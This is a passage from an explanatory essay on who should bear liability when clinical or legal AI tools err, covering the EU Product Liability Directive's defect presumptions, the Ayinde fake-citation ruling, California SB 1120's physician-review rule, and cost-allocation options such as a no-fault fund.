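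These duties were due to start in August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them. *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (Society for Computers & Law, 2026) reports that Parliament and the member states agreed on a new timetable in May. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for areas such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

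### When a doctor approved a defective product

The EU's new Product Liability Directive will apply sooner, to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires.

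A family with no access to an opaque model would still find it difficult to prove a defect. But if the family presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the Directive lets a court order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court must also presume that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose that evidence, if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

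A court must also presume a defect, or a causal link, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the family shows that the defect or link is likely. The company may rebut any of these presumptions.

Suppose the man with sepsis survives with lasting injuries, and his lawyers obtain company test results showing that the model was much less accurate for patients on beta-blockers. The company told nobody, so he has a good argument that the model was defective. If the company had clearly warned hospitals not to use the model for these patients, his argument would be weaker, and the hospital would have to explain why it ignored the warning. A wrong prediction alone doesn't prove a defect, because even a good model with a stated error rate will miss some cases.

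The doctor's signature doesn't reduce what the company owes the patient. If a defect in the tool and someone else's mistake together caused the harm, the company is still liable to the patient for all of it. If the patient lost €300,000, he could claim the whole sum from the company, even if the doctor should have read his drug chart. The company might then recover part of it from the hospital under national law. In New Jersey, by contrast, the blood-bank association had to pay only its 30 per cent share.

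The company also can't avoid liability to the patient through a contract clause that puts all responsibility on the doctor. She and the hospital may still be liable for negligence under national law. The Directive therefore protects patients from a situation where a doctor has signed but nobody can pay compensation, though it doesn't prevent the company and the hospital from disputing who was at fault.

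### Cheap checks and expensive ones

How much the law should expect of a signer depends partly on how much time and effort checking takes. In *Ayinde* (2025), lawyers had cited judgments that did not exist. The High Court in England held that lawyers who use AI for legal research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them.

It is fair to require a lawyer to check the citations an AI gives her. If looking up a case takes two minutes, she can check 20 citations in 40 minutes, and any invented case will not turn up. She doesn't need to know how the AI produced it. Finding out whether a real case supports her argument takes longer, but reading cases is her job whether or not she uses AI.

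California's SB 1120 requires human review at a step where checking takes much more work. Health insurers may use AI when they review claims, but only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary. That person has to consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances. If each review takes 15 minutes, 20 refusals take five hours, and two careful doctors may still disagree about some of them.

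An insurer therefore has much more to gain from skipping the check than a lawyer does, and its skipped checks are harder to detect. A lawyer's opponent can expose a fake citation by looking it up, but a patient who is refused coverage can't tell whether anyone read his file. The duty to consider his circumstances matters more than the signature, because an insurer could satisfy a rule that required only a signature in about a second per claim. To enforce the duty, a regulator would probably need records of which files doctors opened and for how long.

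### Who should pay

Lawmakers can leave most of the liability for AI errors with the clinician who signs, under the ordinary law of negligence. This is simple, and it gives her a reason to read the drug chart. But she can't retrain the model, and if she fears being sued for every error, she may order tests that patients don't need. She may also follow the tool whenever departing from it seems legally riskier, just as doctors might follow guidelines if doing so protected them from liability.

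The advantage of making the hospital pay is that the hospital chooses the tool, sets the cutoff and decides how much time doctors have. It can also keep records of errors that no single doctor would notice. But a small hospital may know little more about the model than its doctors do, and may give up a useful tool because it can't afford the risk.

The developer can often correct an error for every hospital at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 hospitals use the same model, which contributes to 10 injuries a year in total, each costing €200,000. By spending €100,000 a year on testing, the developer could find and correct the faults that cause half of them, saving €1 million a year. A hospital could find the same faults by spending €30,000 a year on its own testing, but it expects only one injury every five years, so this would save it just €20,000 a year. The developer therefore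 has a financial reason to test if it must pay for the injuries, but if each hospital pays for its own and they don't act together, none of them has one.

But if the other five injuries happen because hospitals leave doctors too little time, making the company pay for those too would give the hospitals less reason to hire more staff. The company would probably raise its price for every hospital, including the well-staffed ones. It might also add so many warnings to protect itself that nobody reads the important one.

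A court could instead divide the loss according to each party's fault. This seems fairest, but experts must work out what the model, the hospital and the doctor each contributed, and the patient may wait years for the result. To spare the patient this wait, a court could let them collect the full amount from any party at fault, and leave that party to recover the others' shares. A party with money may then end up paying the share of one without any.

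Lawmakers could also set up a fund, financed by a charge on developers and hospitals, that pays injured patients without requiring proof of fault. A fund could pay sooner and spend less on lawyers than lawsuits would. Its administrators would still have to decide which injuries the tool caused, because many patients with sepsis would become seriously ill even with prompt treatment. If every company pays the same charge, a careless one has little reason to improve. The charge could rise with a tool's record of errors, but companies and hospitals would then have a reason not to report errors.
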